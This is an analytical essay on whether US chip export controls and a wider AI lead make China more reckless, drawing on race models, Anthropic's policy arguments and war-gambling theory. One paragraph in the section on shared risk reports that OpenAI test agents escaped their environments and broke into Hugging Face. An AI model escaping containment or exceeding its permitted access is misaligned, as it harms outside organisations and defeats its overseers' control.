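# Whether a wider AI capability gap makes the state that is behind more reckless

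## Chip controls, the AI gap and what counts as reckless

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports to China of advanced chips for artificial intelligence (AI) and the equipment for making them. Since November 2026 the restrictions have also covered much of the computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. Developers train and run AI models on thousands of these chips at once, so a country with fewer of them can run fewer experiments and serve fewer users. The controls aim to keep China in that position.

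Supporters of the controls also argue from safety. Advanced AI may do serious harm if its makers rush, and a country that is well ahead can use some of its lead to test its models and fix the problems it finds. *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 analysis from Rhodium Group, a research firm that follows China, describes a version of this argument that the AI developer Anthropic and many advocates of strict controls now press. If AI is dangerous enough to justify speed limits, they argue, the United States can risk slowing down only if China does too.

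The opposing worry is that the state that falls behind may skip safety work to catch up, steal what it cannot build, or strike its rival before the rival's lead becomes permanent. If chip controls widen the gap between the United States and China, does China behave more dangerously, and does that outweigh whatever caution the American lead allows? Theorists who model AI races disagree. In some models a large lead makes the race safer, and in others the danger is greatest when the gap is moderate.

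The *leader* is the state or company that is ahead in AI, and the *laggard* is the one behind. The *compute gap* is the ratio between the two sides' computing power, or "compute". The *capability gap* is how far the laggard's best models trail the leader's, usually measured in months. Chip controls directly affect only the compute gap. They make China more reckless only if having fewer chips leads to weaker models, and those weaker models, or the expectation of them, lead Beijing or Chinese companies to make riskier choices.

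### The controls in December 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, issues and enforces the controls. It has tightened them since 2022, though with reversals, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide to the newest rule by the law firm Morrison Foerster. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme. The Trump administration declined to enforce it and repealed most of it in November 2026.

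In January 2026, BIS loosened its controls on selling China Nvidia's H200, a powerful processor for training and running AI models, and chips of similar or lower performance. Officials previously presumed that they would refuse a licence for these sales. They now judge each application on its merits, under conditions set out in the Federal Register (2026). The exporter must show that American customers will not go short, and may send China at most half as many units of a product as it ships to customers in the United States. An independent American laboratory must confirm the chips' performance before export. The presumption of refusal still applies to Chinese-owned companies that want the chips for sites outside China.

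Under this policy Washington approved H200 sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, and Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. Shipments then stopped, and according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), Nvidia's interim chief executive gave no reason. But Beijing had been holding back imports to reduce its dependence on American technology, and around 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting its approval. Part of China's chip shortage is therefore Beijing's own choice, which weakens the argument that the controls alone leave China with few options.

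Chinese developers could also get American chips by renting them in data centres outside China. The interim final rule that took effect on 19 November restricts this. According to BIS (2026), the Treasury and the White House's National Security Council wrote it to stop companies using data centres in third countries to get around the limits on physical shipments. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies with headquarters, or a parent company, in China. The threshold is 12 million points on the official scale of processing power. A chip at the ceiling of the January policy scores just under 21,000, so fewer than 600 such chips reach the threshold, a small number for training a leading model. Operators cannot avoid the rule by spreading the work over several linked sites. Those already serving Chinese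 customers above the threshold have until mid-February 2027 to obtain a licence.

The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because BIS regards those countries as likely channels for diversion. Qualifying American-owned buyers are exempt. The rule also narrows the ways foreign chip factories can make advanced processors for Chinese designers.

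On 23 November the Commerce Department placed Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, and six other firms in Southeast Asia on the Entity List, a trade blacklist. Suppliers now need a licence to send these firms anything covered by US export law, and officials refuse applications by default. The department cited a significant risk that the firms would divert chips. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) notes that it did not assert that any diversion had taken place, and The Straits Times' *US blacklists S’pore-based chip firm Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) reports that Megaspeed says its business was lawful.

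Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November amid allegations about his ties to a former Megaspeed executive, and has since returned with President Trump's backing. Analysts in The Star's *How Jensen Huang’s Nvidia return could deepen US rift* (2026) expect his return to widen the split between the White House and Congress and to strengthen bipartisan support for tighter curbs.

### The compute gap

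Rhodium Group compares the computing power installed in the United States with all the computing power available to Chinese firms, and projects the ratio under two American policies. Under a transactional policy, Washington lets Chinese firms rent American compute, but only from the large US cloud companies. Under strict enforcement, it shuts down unlicensed renting and smuggling and withdraws the H200 licences.

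| US policy | Compute gap in 2027 | Gap in 2030 if Chinese chip production disappoints | Gap in 2030 if Chinese chip production grows well |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Transactional | 7x (the peak) | 5x | 3x |
| Strict enforcement | 12x | 17x | 5x |

Strict enforcement doubles the 2027 compute gap, from 6x to 12x. If the American stock stays about the same, Chinese firms lose roughly half the compute they would otherwise have had. That loss reflects how much they depend on American chips that they rent, smuggle or buy under licence. A state that is behind and faces losing that much within about a year has more reason to react than one whose position erodes slowly.

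By 2030 China's own factories matter at least as much as Washington's policy. The gap is 5x if Washington enforces controls strictly and China's chip industry succeeds, and it is also 5x if Washington takes a transactional approach and the industry does not succeed. The main objection to strict controls, which Rhodium attributes to Huang and others, is that tighter limits speed up China's path to self-reliance. If this is right, strict enforcement itself makes the 5x outcome more likely than the 17x one. Rhodium expects a muddled path between the two policies, with neither winning outright.

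Smuggling makes even the present ratio uncertain. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), published by the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. Part of the evidence comes from trade statistics: China records 75 times more server imports from Taiwan, by value, than Taiwan records as exports to China. Much of that mismatch has an innocent cause, since China records where goods were made and Taiwan records where it sent them, and the trade category includes ordinary servers as well. Price is stronger evidence, because servers that pass through Malaysia and Indonesia average around 400,000 dollars each, far too much for ordinary machines. That makes large-scale diversion hard to doubt, although it does not establish the total.

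### The capability gap, and why the two measures differ

A capability gap of six months means that the laggard's best model today is about as good as the leader's best model was six months ago. Estimates from autumn 2026 put the American lead at between a few months and nine months. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, written for the research organisation Forethought, describes a lead of a few months in research. Parekh (2026), in the industry newsletter *AI*, describes the lead as growing from between three and six months to nine. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*, writes that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind.

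The nine-month figure is closer to a forecast than a measurement, and it combines the effects of several causes. Parekh and Ahmed link the widening to a crackdown on distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one) as well as to the loss of chips, so chip controls can explain only part of it.

Parrack puts the American advantage in compute at about nine to one, so a lead of only months looks surprisingly small.

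Part of the answer is that several American developers share the country's stock of chips and use much of it to serve customers. Parrack estimates that one leading US lab has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart.

Research also speeds up more slowly than compute grows. Some experiments have to wait for the results of others, so running more of them at once helps less and less. Parrack estimates that a lab with 3.5 times the compute of another may do research about 1.9 times as fast if their models are equally capable, which is close to a square-root rule (the square root of 3.5 is 1.87).

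A simple calculation turns this into months. If two labs start level and the leader works *r* times as fast, then after *t* months the laggard is where the leader was after *t*/*r* months, so the gap is *t* × (1 − 1/*r*). With *r* at 1.9, the gap after a year is about 5.7 months. If the leader's compute advantage doubles from 3.5 times to 7 and the square-root pattern still holds, *r* rises to about 2.6 and the gap after a year is about 7.5 months. Doubling the compute ratio, which is the size of Rhodium's strict-enforcement shock, therefore adds less than two months to the gap after a year.

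The calculation assumes that the laggard learns nothing from the leader, but in practice laggards learn a great deal. Parrack calls the American lead illusory if China can copy models or research secrets and close much of the gap overnight. Copying narrows the capability gap even while the compute gap widens.

The compute gap and the capability gap may come to track each other more closely. As AI systems take over more of the work of AI research, compute can do the work of researchers as well as run experiments, so an advantage in chips leads more directly to faster progress. Parrack expects this, and it also underlies the dispute Rhodium describes over "recursive self-improvement", the use of AI to build the next generation of AI. Some think fully automating the process would give the front-runner a decisive lead, while others expect gradual gains. On the first view, a compute gap that has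 so far set China back only months could soon lose it the race, and Beijing might react to that prospect well before the effect appears in the capability gap.

Compute also matters outside research. Parrack notes that if both countries had equally good models, the United States could still run about nine times as many copies in its economy and armed forces. A country with less compute could therefore match its rival on every benchmark and still feel that it was losing.

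### Three kinds of recklessness

People who warn that a trailing state will become reckless have quite different acts in mind.

The mildest form of recklessness is **cutting safety corners**, which means skipping or shortening the work that finds and fixes dangers in a model. A developer might release a model after a week of testing instead of two months, or let it act on the open internet without monitoring. Usually the company makes this decision, and the government either presses it to hurry or doesn't intervene.

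**Stealing models** means using hackers, insiders or intelligence services to take the leader's model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or research secrets. Parrack judges that American labs are not on course to secure themselves against a determined state. Distillation is a borderline case.

**Sabotage or attack** means damaging the leading state's ability to continue advancing in AI. It ranges from cyberattacks on data centres to military action, for instance against Taiwan, where the contract manufacturer TSMC makes the H200 chip. A country's political leaders make the decision, and the main danger is possible retaliation.

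Corner-cutting, theft and sabotage need separate treatment because a wider gap can make one less likely and another more likely. A state so far behind that saving a few weeks on testing would not change the result may stop cutting corners. That state also has more to gain from theft than it would if the gap were narrower. It might be tempted by sabotage only if it expects the leader's advantage to become irreversible. Theft can also eliminate the months of slack that were supposed to let the leader be cautious, while corner-cutting by the state behind leaves them intact.

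The controls have made China more reckless only if it takes risks that it would not have taken with more chips. Chinese developers might do less safety testing than American ones because they have smaller budgets or weaker models, and would do just as little if the gap closed. China might also have spied on American laboratories even without a gap.

### Safety, speed and who bears the risk

The fear of corner-cutting assumes a *safety-performance tradeoff*, in which time or effort spent on safety slows a competitor down. Suppose two neighbours are each renovating a house, and the only tenant in town will rent whichever is ready first. Having the wiring checked takes a week. The neighbour who is a month ahead can have it checked and still get the tenant. The one who is behind might skip the check, or he might have it done anyway because skipping it would not save enough time to win the tenant.

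How much the first neighbour should care depends on how far the damage from bad wiring would spread. If it would ruin only the house it is in, the risk is *private*. The careless neighbour bears the damage himself, and his rival might even gain from it. The risk is *shared* if the wiring could start a fire that burns down the whole terrace. Her own inspection would not protect her from that fire, so she has a selfish reason to want his wiring checked too.

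A faulty AI model that wrecks its developer's own systems is a private disaster, but one that escapes human control and spreads could be a shared one. Incidents so far fall in between. In the summer of 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environments and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI has since notified more than 100 organisations of misbehaviour by its agents, Parrack reports. Some of the harm fell on outsiders, but it came nowhere near affecting the whole world. The more widely AI disasters are shared, the less a cautious American lead is worth if it makes China careless.

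Parrack uses the same episodes to question whether speed and safety trade off. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release delayed OpenAI by weeks to months, and a steadier pace might have been no slower overall. One company's bad year can't settle the question, because nobody knows how fast a more careful OpenAI would have moved. But to the extent that Parrack is right, a lagging state that cuts corners falls further behind. That would remove the reason to cut corners, though not necessarily the temptation, because a government in a hurry may believe in the tradeoff even if it doesn't exist.

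## The case that a large lead makes the race safer

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, presents a short mathematical model of the idea that a big enough lead lets the leader do safety work. The safety arguments for chip controls follow much the same logic, so the model helps show which premises those arguments need.

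### The race model

In a simple model, several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a *capability*, a number measuring how good it is at building AI, and chooses a *safety level* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score finishes first. This is the simplest form of the safety-performance tradeoff, since each increase in a team's safety level lowers its score by the same amount.

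The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended. A team that wins with a safety level of 0.6 has a 60% chance of success and a 40% chance of causing a disaster. The losers' safety levels have no direct effect, because the race ends when the first team builds its AI.

Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it, so the risk is fully shared. It values a rival's success at 1 minus *enmity*, so a team with enmity 0 does not mind who wins, while a team with enmity 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues assume that all teams have the same enmity and leave aside values above 1, at which a team would prefer a disaster to its rival's victory.

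### Why the gap limits the leader's caution

Suppose there are two teams that know each other's capabilities. The leader is ahead by 0.3, and enmity is 0.5.

If the leader takes every precaution, its safety level is 1, and the laggard can win by setting its own just below 0.7. The laggard then has about a 70% chance of a success worth 1, for an expected payoff of about 0.7. If it lets the leader win, the leader is certain to succeed, but that success is worth only 0.5 to the laggard. So the laggard lowers its safety to win. The leader then lowers its own safety a little to get back in front, the laggard responds by lowering its safety again, and both levels keep falling.

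The undercutting stops when the leader reaches 0.6. The laggard would then have to drop to 0.3 to win, and winning at that level is worth 0.3 to it. Letting the leader win is worth the same, 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. The laggard gains nothing by undercutting, so the leader can stay at 0.6.

The general rule follows from the same comparison. Let *s* be the leader's safety level, *g* the gap and *e* the enmity. The laggard gains by undercutting the leader if *s* − *g* is greater than *s* × (1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > *g*/*e*. It gives up *g* in safety to win, but avoids a loss of *s* × *e*. The leader can therefore raise its safety level to *g*/*e* without giving the laggard a reason to undercut it. Once the gap is at least as large as the enmity, the leader can take every precaution.

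| Gap | Leader's safety level at enmity 0.5 | Risk of disaster at enmity 0.5 | Risk of disaster at enmity 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 80% | 90% |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 40% | 70% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 50% |

Only the laggard's enmity matters in this rule, because the laggard decides whether to undercut. The limit therefore depends on how much Beijing would hate to lose to Washington, not on how much Washington would hate to lose to Beijing.

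In the model, a gap of 0.3 means the laggard must give up 0.3 of its precautions to draw level. The gap has no natural unit such as months, but if the full set of precautions would take a year, a gap of 0.5 is roughly a six-month lead. This conversion assumes that every month of safety work removes the same amount of risk, which is unlikely, but it allows a comparison between the model and the leads people propose.

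### What the laggard does in the model

The more capable team always wins this race, so the laggard's recklessness can raise the risk of disaster only by making the leader less careful. To stay in front, the leader must keep its safety level no more than *g* above the laggard's. In the example, the laggard plans a safety level of 0.3 and the leader 0.6. If the laggard dropped all its precautions, the leader would have to cut its safety level to 0.3, and the risk of disaster would rise from 40% to 70%.

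Planning carelessly does no harm to a team that is going to lose, so *g*/*e* is the leader's best case. The laggard would still prefer a careful leader, since a disaster would hurt both teams. But the leader will be careful only if the laggard can convince it that the laggard is being careful too.

Falling behind does make a team plan less carefully in one version of the model, in which each team knows only its own capability. With two teams, a team of capability *x* then chooses a safety level of *x*/(1 + *e*), up to a maximum of 1. At enmity 0.5, a team with capability 0.9 chooses 0.6 and a team with capability 0.3 chooses 0.2. Their scores are 0.3 and 0.1, so the stronger team wins again and nobody ever builds the weaker team's more dangerous AI. (Armstrong and colleagues also found that teams can become more dangerous as they learn more about one another's capabilities.)

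The model supports the claim that a wider gap lets the leader be more careful. It cannot settle whether a trailing state becomes dangerous, because it rules out the ways in which that could matter. In the model, the trailing state cannot overtake the leader by luck, steal its work, attack it, or build its own AI a year later and lose control of it.

### Anthropic's case for a lead of one to two years

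Anthropic's *2028*, a policy paper from May 2026, describes two possible futures. In one, the United States has tightened chip controls and stopped most distillation, and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead. In the other, Chinese developers have kept their access to American chips and models and trail by only a few months.

Most of the safety argument concerns the second future. Anthropic argues that when Chinese developers are close behind, companies in both countries will feel more pressure to release AI models without careful testing. This is the small-gap case in the model. Anthropic also says that governments may hold back from regulating AI for fear of losing ground, an effect the model doesn't include.

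The paper gives less detail on how the United States would use a long lead. According to the paper, Chinese developers would not match the American models of 2028 until 2029 or 2030, which would give democracies "breathing room" to set rules and norms for AI. Anthropic does not commit American companies to developing AI more slowly during that time. In the race model, the leader becomes more careful because it has no other use for its lead. Real companies could use theirs to win customers, increase profits or get further ahead.

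In a February 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested that if the United States were two years ahead, it could spend six months of that time making its AI safe and still be in front. He said a country can stay ahead by speeding up, which leaves less time to be careful, or by holding its rival back. Export controls hold the rival back, so they add to the lead without using up the time. Amodei presented this as his best guess and allowed that it "may be futile".

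Amodei has kept to the argument since then, while asking for more caution. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used it for alignment, the work of making AI systems behave as their makers intend. According to Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, Amodei also wrote in that essay that democracies can slow down only by the size of their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that the international part of his plan was to coordinate with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls".

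The limit Bauschard reports matches the worst case in the model, where the laggard takes no precautions and the leader can slow down only by the length of its lead. The leader's safety level equals the laggard's plus the gap, so if Chinese developers also spend two months testing their models, American developers can slow down by their lead plus two months. Amodei expects Chinese projects to run the alignment risks that American companies are trying to prevent, so he would probably put that extra time close to zero.

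### How much lead safety needs

In Amodei's 2025 example, a lead much shorter than two years is enough. If safety work takes six months, a laggard that skips all of it gains six months, so a leader six months ahead can finish the work without losing its place, however hostile its rival is. Seth (2026) reports in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* that Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security policy, put the average American lead at six to nine months in July 2026. By that estimate, the United States already has the buffer Amodei wanted.

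His 2026 estimate is more demanding. If alignment needs an extra year and China takes no precautions, a lead of six to nine months covers half to three-quarters of the work. If it needs two years, the same lead covers between a quarter and three-eighths. Anthropic's 2028 target of a 12-to-24-month lead makes sense if the work takes that long, because such a lead would cover all of it. The case for a large lead therefore depends on how long the safety work takes, and nobody has a good estimate of that.

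The case also depends on chip controls being able to produce such a lead. Chhabra said that the United States could have been 12 to 18 months ahead if Chinese companies had not distilled American models. By his account, stopping distillation alone would bring the lead into Anthropic's target range. Under Parrack's square-root pattern, by contrast, doubling the compute ratio adds less than two months to the gap over a year. Anthropic argues that developers need a minimum amount of compute to distil effectively, so tighter chip controls would hinder distillation too. Like Parrack, it also expects a compute advantage to matter more as AI takes over research. If so, the square-root pattern understates the effect of chip controls over the next few years.

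Scott Alexander makes a different argument that depends on safety being cheap. In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a 2025 essay on his blog Astral Codex Ten, he replies to people who oppose safety rules because the rules might help China win. He estimates that the United States has ten times as much compute as China, and that this gives it a lead of one to two years.

The leading safety bills at the time asked large developers to publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers and test whether their models could help cause mass casualties. Alexander allows $25 million for one company's tests, a thousandth or less of the $25 billion to $75 billion needed to train a model such as GPT-6. People who worked at AI labs told him that delay and complexity would bring the total cost to about 1% of the training budget, and he adds another 1% for the next round of rules.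 With that 2% gone, an American developer that could have trained a model 10 times as large as China's best could still train one about 9.8 times as large. Selling China advanced chips could cut the American advantage to about twofold.

Alexander's arithmetic is correct, but it removes most of the safety case for a large lead. A country with only twice its rival's compute could give up the same 2% and still have 1.96 times as much. By his figures, chip controls help America win, which is mostly why he wants them, but they make little difference to whether it can be careful and still stay ahead. His figures also mean that a Chinese developer would gain almost nothing by skipping the same tests, so being behind in the race would not explain a decision to skip them.

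Amodei's proposals for legislation include more burdensome measures, such as speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement and a deliberate slowing of the whole field. A six-month delay would use up a quarter to a half of the lead that Alexander estimates. Alexander accepts that several measures, each with a burden of around 10%, could decide a close race. Almost any lead is long enough to allow for tests, but a pause long enough to solve alignment might use up the entire lead that Anthropic is asking for.

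In the model, the risk of disaster also depends on how much safety precautions slow a team down. When two teams are each equally likely to have any capability between 0 and 1, and both know the two capabilities, the average risk at enmity 0.5 is about 42%. If precautions slow the teams half as much, the risk falls to about 23%. Safety methods that slow teams less would therefore help even if the gap stayed the same, and they would help the laggard as well.

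### The second-placed team may be American

The gap in the model is between the best team and the second-best, whatever countries they are in. In the ChinaTalk interview, Amodei counted three to five American companies and one Chinese company that could build models at or near the frontier. If the two best teams are both American, pushing China from third place to fifth does not improve the leader's safety, because the leader is still worried about the other American company.

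Having more teams also makes the race more dangerous. Increasing the number from two to five, with everything else unchanged, raises the average risk from 42% to 67%, because the best two of five teams are usually closer together than two teams on their own.

The argument for chip controls treats the United States as a single team. Amodei answers that one law can bind all the American companies, whereas no authority can bind both the United States and China. This is a fair reply, but the benefit then depends on that law. In his September essay, he calls for coordination between companies in democratic countries and concedes that some forms are legally difficult and need government support. If Washington tightens chip controls but leaves its own companies to race, it widens the gap with China and gets very little of the caution that a lead is supposed to allow.

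### Controls can raise enmity too

The leader's caution is limited by *g*/*e*, the capability gap divided by enmity, so widening the gap helps only if enmity grows by a smaller proportion. If the gap is 0.2 and enmity is 0.4, the leader's safety level is 0.5. If tighter controls widen the gap to 0.3 but also raise Beijing's enmity to 0.6, the safety level stays at 0.5. If enmity rises to 0.75 instead, the safety level falls to 0.4.

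Some Chinese reactions point in that direction. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry took Amodei's September essay as proof that America is pursuing "technological hegemony in AI". Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models, which is a good reason to examine the company's arguments closely but not to think them wrong. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) quotes Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, who wrote that he especially did not want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI.

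These reactions are weak evidence about enmity in the model's sense. The ministry was speaking for an audience and Liu for himself, so neither reaction shows what risks Beijing would take to avoid coming second. They also don't separate the effect of the chip controls from the effect of what Americans say about China. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, supports export controls but thinks an aggressively adversarial framing makes good outcomes less likely. If he is right, Washington could keep the controls and avoid some of the enmity.

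Armstrong and colleagues suggest lowering enmity by building trust, sharing technology and merging rival projects. Sharing technology would also narrow the gap, so their advice conflicts with chip controls, even though a wide gap is safer under their formula. Choosing between sharing technology and chip controls would require knowing how much each affects the gap and the enmity, and there is no obvious way to measure enmity.

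Anthropic expects a large lead to make cooperation easier, because the United States would have more influence over AI safety in China. Salib (2026) disputes part of this in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, a legal analysis. He argues that China will not accept a deal to slow AI development that keeps it permanently in second place, and that Washington should be ready to threaten to throttle trade to get a mutual deal. On that view, a large lead gives the United States bargaining power only if it is willing to bargain over the lead.

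### When the laggard arrives later

The model and the policy argument differ most over whether the race has an end. In the model, it ends with the first powerful AI, and nobody has to worry about the second. Anthropic rejects this and describes an ongoing contest for advantage. In its paper's better scenario, Chinese developers still reach the American level of 2028 a year or two later.

A Chinese developer could then have a disaster with a model of that level in 2029 or 2030, however carefully American companies had built theirs. If the risk is shared, a longer lead only delays that danger. Bauschard raises a related worry that, in the meantime, an overwhelming American lead might make China think its chance to act is running out.

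Amodei gives a partial answer in his November essay, where he writes that well-built AI systems are likely to be among the best tools for defending against careless or malicious ones. A country a year ahead could use its models to find and fix software weaknesses before its rival's models can exploit them. As an early example, Anthropic's paper reports that the makers of the Firefox browser, with access to Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic released only to selected partners, fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025.

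Defence of this kind works best against foreseeable attacks, such as hacking. It may work less well against an AI system that unexpectedly escapes its developer's control. The value of the lead would then depend heavily on how carefully Chinese developers had built their models while they were behind.

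## The case that a state left behind takes more risks

The fear that a state will be careless when it is behind is based mostly on research on war. Rulers who are losing a war often fight on, and sometimes take wild risks, long after their country would be better off making peace. Some critics of chip controls fear that Beijing could end up in a similar position.

### Why a ruler fights on in a losing war

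Downs and Rocke (1994), in *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection*, explain this as a problem of supervision. Citizens know far less about a foreign war than their head of government does, so they can't tell a sensible decision that turned out badly from a foolish one. They judge by the result and remove a leader who loses. This discourages leaders from starting reckless wars. But a leader whose war is going badly will lose office if he stops, so he carries on with a war that the citizens would end if they knew what he knows. Downs and Rocke call this *gambling for resurrection*.

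Suppose a country at war would lose 10 by settling. If it fights on, it has a 10% chance of winning and losing nothing, and a 90% chance of being defeated and losing 50. The expected loss from fighting on is 45, so the country should settle. But its ruler is certain to lose office if he settles and has a 10% chance of keeping it if he fights on. If he cares only about staying in office, he fights on.

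Small changes to the example reverse his choice. Here his office is worth 1 to him.

| Ruler's situation | Value of settling | Value of fighting on | Choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| He loses office, and nothing more, in any defeat | 0 | 0.1 | Fights |
| The worse defeat also sends him to prison, which costs him another 0.5 | 0 | −0.35 | Settles |
| He has a 20% chance of keeping office if he settles | 0.2 | 0.1 | Settles |

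The ruler fights only if a worse defeat would hurt him little more than a mild one. If his chance of victory is 10%, any extra punishment greater than one-ninth of the value he places on his office deters him. He must also have no acceptable way to stop fighting, because he would prefer even a modest chance of staying in power after a settlement to a very small chance of victory.

His personal stakes also have to be very large. If he feels the country's losses as his own, fighting on adds 35 to his average loss. A 10% chance of keeping office makes up for that only if office is worth more than 350 to him, seven times the country's loss in the worst defeat.

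Goemans (2000), in *War and Punishment*, asks which rulers meet these conditions. Democratic leaders tend to leave losing wars quickly to appease the public, and dictators do the same so that their enemies at home don't overthrow them. The dangerous cases are the governments in between, which shut much of the population out of power but can only partly repress it. Their leaders expect severe punishment for even a moderate defeat. According to Goemans, such leaders refuse to lower their war aims when they learn that they will probably lose, and sometimes raise them.

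### What the side that is ahead can do

Goemans and Fey (2008), in *Risky but Rational*, show that leaders may gamble even when the public knows as much as they do. In their model, a leader stays in office if more than half of the people whose support he needs back him, and their support depends on how much of the disputed prize he wins. A leader who is likely to be removed therefore gains from a risky strategy even if it doesn't improve the average result, while a leader whose position is safe avoids risk.

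The side that is ahead can sometimes prevent the gamble by making a concession. Suppose its leader needs half of the prize to stay in office. If the losing leader can survive with 40%, they can divide the prize so that both stay in office, and they settle. If the losing leader needs two-thirds, no division keeps both in office, and the leader who is ahead prefers to let his rival gamble because he would lose his own job by conceding enough to prevent it.

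Goemans and Fey trace this risk-taking through Germany's decision to begin unrestricted submarine warfare against merchant ships. By late 1916 Germany's leaders expected to lose a long war. They had refused to share power with the working class, so they needed conquered land and payments from the enemy to reward workers for their sacrifices. Britain's leaders could offer the vote instead.

In December 1916 the new British prime minister, David Lloyd George, announced peace terms that British leaders knew Germany would refuse and might answer with its submarines. On 9 January 1917 Germany's leaders decided on unrestricted submarine warfare, although they expected this to bring the United States into the war. "We count upon war with America", Field Marshal Hindenburg had noted the day before. The chancellor asked the navy where Germany would stand if the admirals were wrong. The admirals replied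 by asking where it would stand in the autumn if it had not used the submarines.

Goemans and Fey use this example to illustrate their model, not as a broad test of it. They suggest that Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941 may have had the same cause. Germany, however, was more than two years into a war, and its leaders feared a revolution. A country whose AI models are nine months behind is in a much less dire position.

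### How losses change the appetite for risk

A state that is behind may also take more risks for psychological reasons, even if its ruler doesn't fear for his job. According to *prospect theory*, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, often their present position, and tend to take more risks to avoid a loss than to make a gain. Many people would rather take a certain $500 than toss a coin to win either $1,000 or nothing. But many of the same people would rather toss a coin to lose either $1,000 or nothing than accept a certain loss of $500.

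Applied to states, prospect theory predicts that leaders will take bigger risks to keep a position than to improve one. Jeffrey Taliaferro, a political scientist, uses it to explain why great powers persist with failing ventures abroad. In his account, senior officials refuse to accept losses of power or prestige, so they keep spending money and losing lives.

In Griffith University's *Power and risk in foreign policy*, the international relations scholar Kai He applies a similar idea to China. He proposes that Chinese leaders are more likely to use coercion in a crisis when they think their political survival is at stake, and more likely to accommodate the other side when they feel secure.

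For chip controls, prospect theory suggests that a sudden loss may be more dangerous than a wide gap. Chinese companies have lived with some kind of gap since 2022 and may have got used to it. Rhodium's strict-enforcement scenario would take away about half of the compute they would otherwise have in 2027, which they could easily experience as a loss. People also adapt quickly to gains, so granting licences for H200 chips and then withdrawing them could cause more resentment than never granting them. (Beijing has been holding back those imports itself, which should soften the effect.)

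Prospect theory predicts that Chinese leaders will be cautious if they compare their position with China's ten years ago, because they are gaining, and will take risks if they compare it with that of the United States, because they are behind. It is hard to know which comparison they make, and anyone who chooses one after the event can make the theory fit whatever happened.

In *Prospect Theory, Operational Code Analysis, and Risk-Taking Behaviour*, Feng and He make prospect theory easier to test by using leaders' beliefs to work out whether those leaders see themselves as gaining or losing. They apply the method to two crises that Xi Jinping faced in 2014, one with Vietnam over an oil rig and one with the United States over a P-8 patrol aircraft. But these two standoffs provide little evidence about whether Beijing would press an AI company to skip its safety tests.

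Levy (1997), in *Prospect Theory, Rational Choice, and International Relations*, accepts the laboratory findings but questions whether we can infer how governments behave from choices between clearly defined gambles for small sums.

### Who applies this to chip controls

Critics of export controls usually make only part of this argument. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* comes closest to making all of it. In its account, tighter controls make Beijing more dangerous through a snowball effect in which Washington takes more aggressive measures to slow Chinese AI and "a cornered China will hunt for leverage", possibly in the Taiwan Strait. But a state looking for leverage still wants a better bargain, unlike a ruler gambling for resurrection, who has given up on bargaining. China also has a much less risky source of leverage than a crisis over Taiwan, because it refines roughly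 90% of the world's rare earths (Graylin and Rosenwasser 2026, *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?*).

Goldstein and Salib (2025) argue in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* that if the United States or China thought its rival was about to leap ahead in military AI, it might start a war at once, because a later war would be harder to win. They compare the contest to a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser is shot in the head. A runner who starts at mile 9.5 should run, they write, but two runners at the starting line should agree to cancel the race.

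The race analogy doesn't cover a runner who is 9.5 miles behind. He can't win by running faster, so he would want to stop the other runner or get the race called off. If the analogy holds, a very wide gap gives China little reason to cut corners on safety but a strong reason to bargain or interfere.

In Goemans and Fey's terms, Salib's claim that China will reject a slowdown that "puts them permanently in second place" is about the smallest share Beijing could accept. The claim concerns a permanent gap, so it doesn't show that a temporary one makes China reckless. Beijing might accept second place for a few years under a deal that let it catch up later.

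Other critics blame the American story of an AI race more than the shortage of chips. *When the Chips Are Down* (2026), by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Liu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim, makes this argument most fully. Transformer's article *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, based largely on the paper, describes how American technology companies used the story to seek export controls, military contracts and lighter regulation. It warns that the story could become self-fulfilling.

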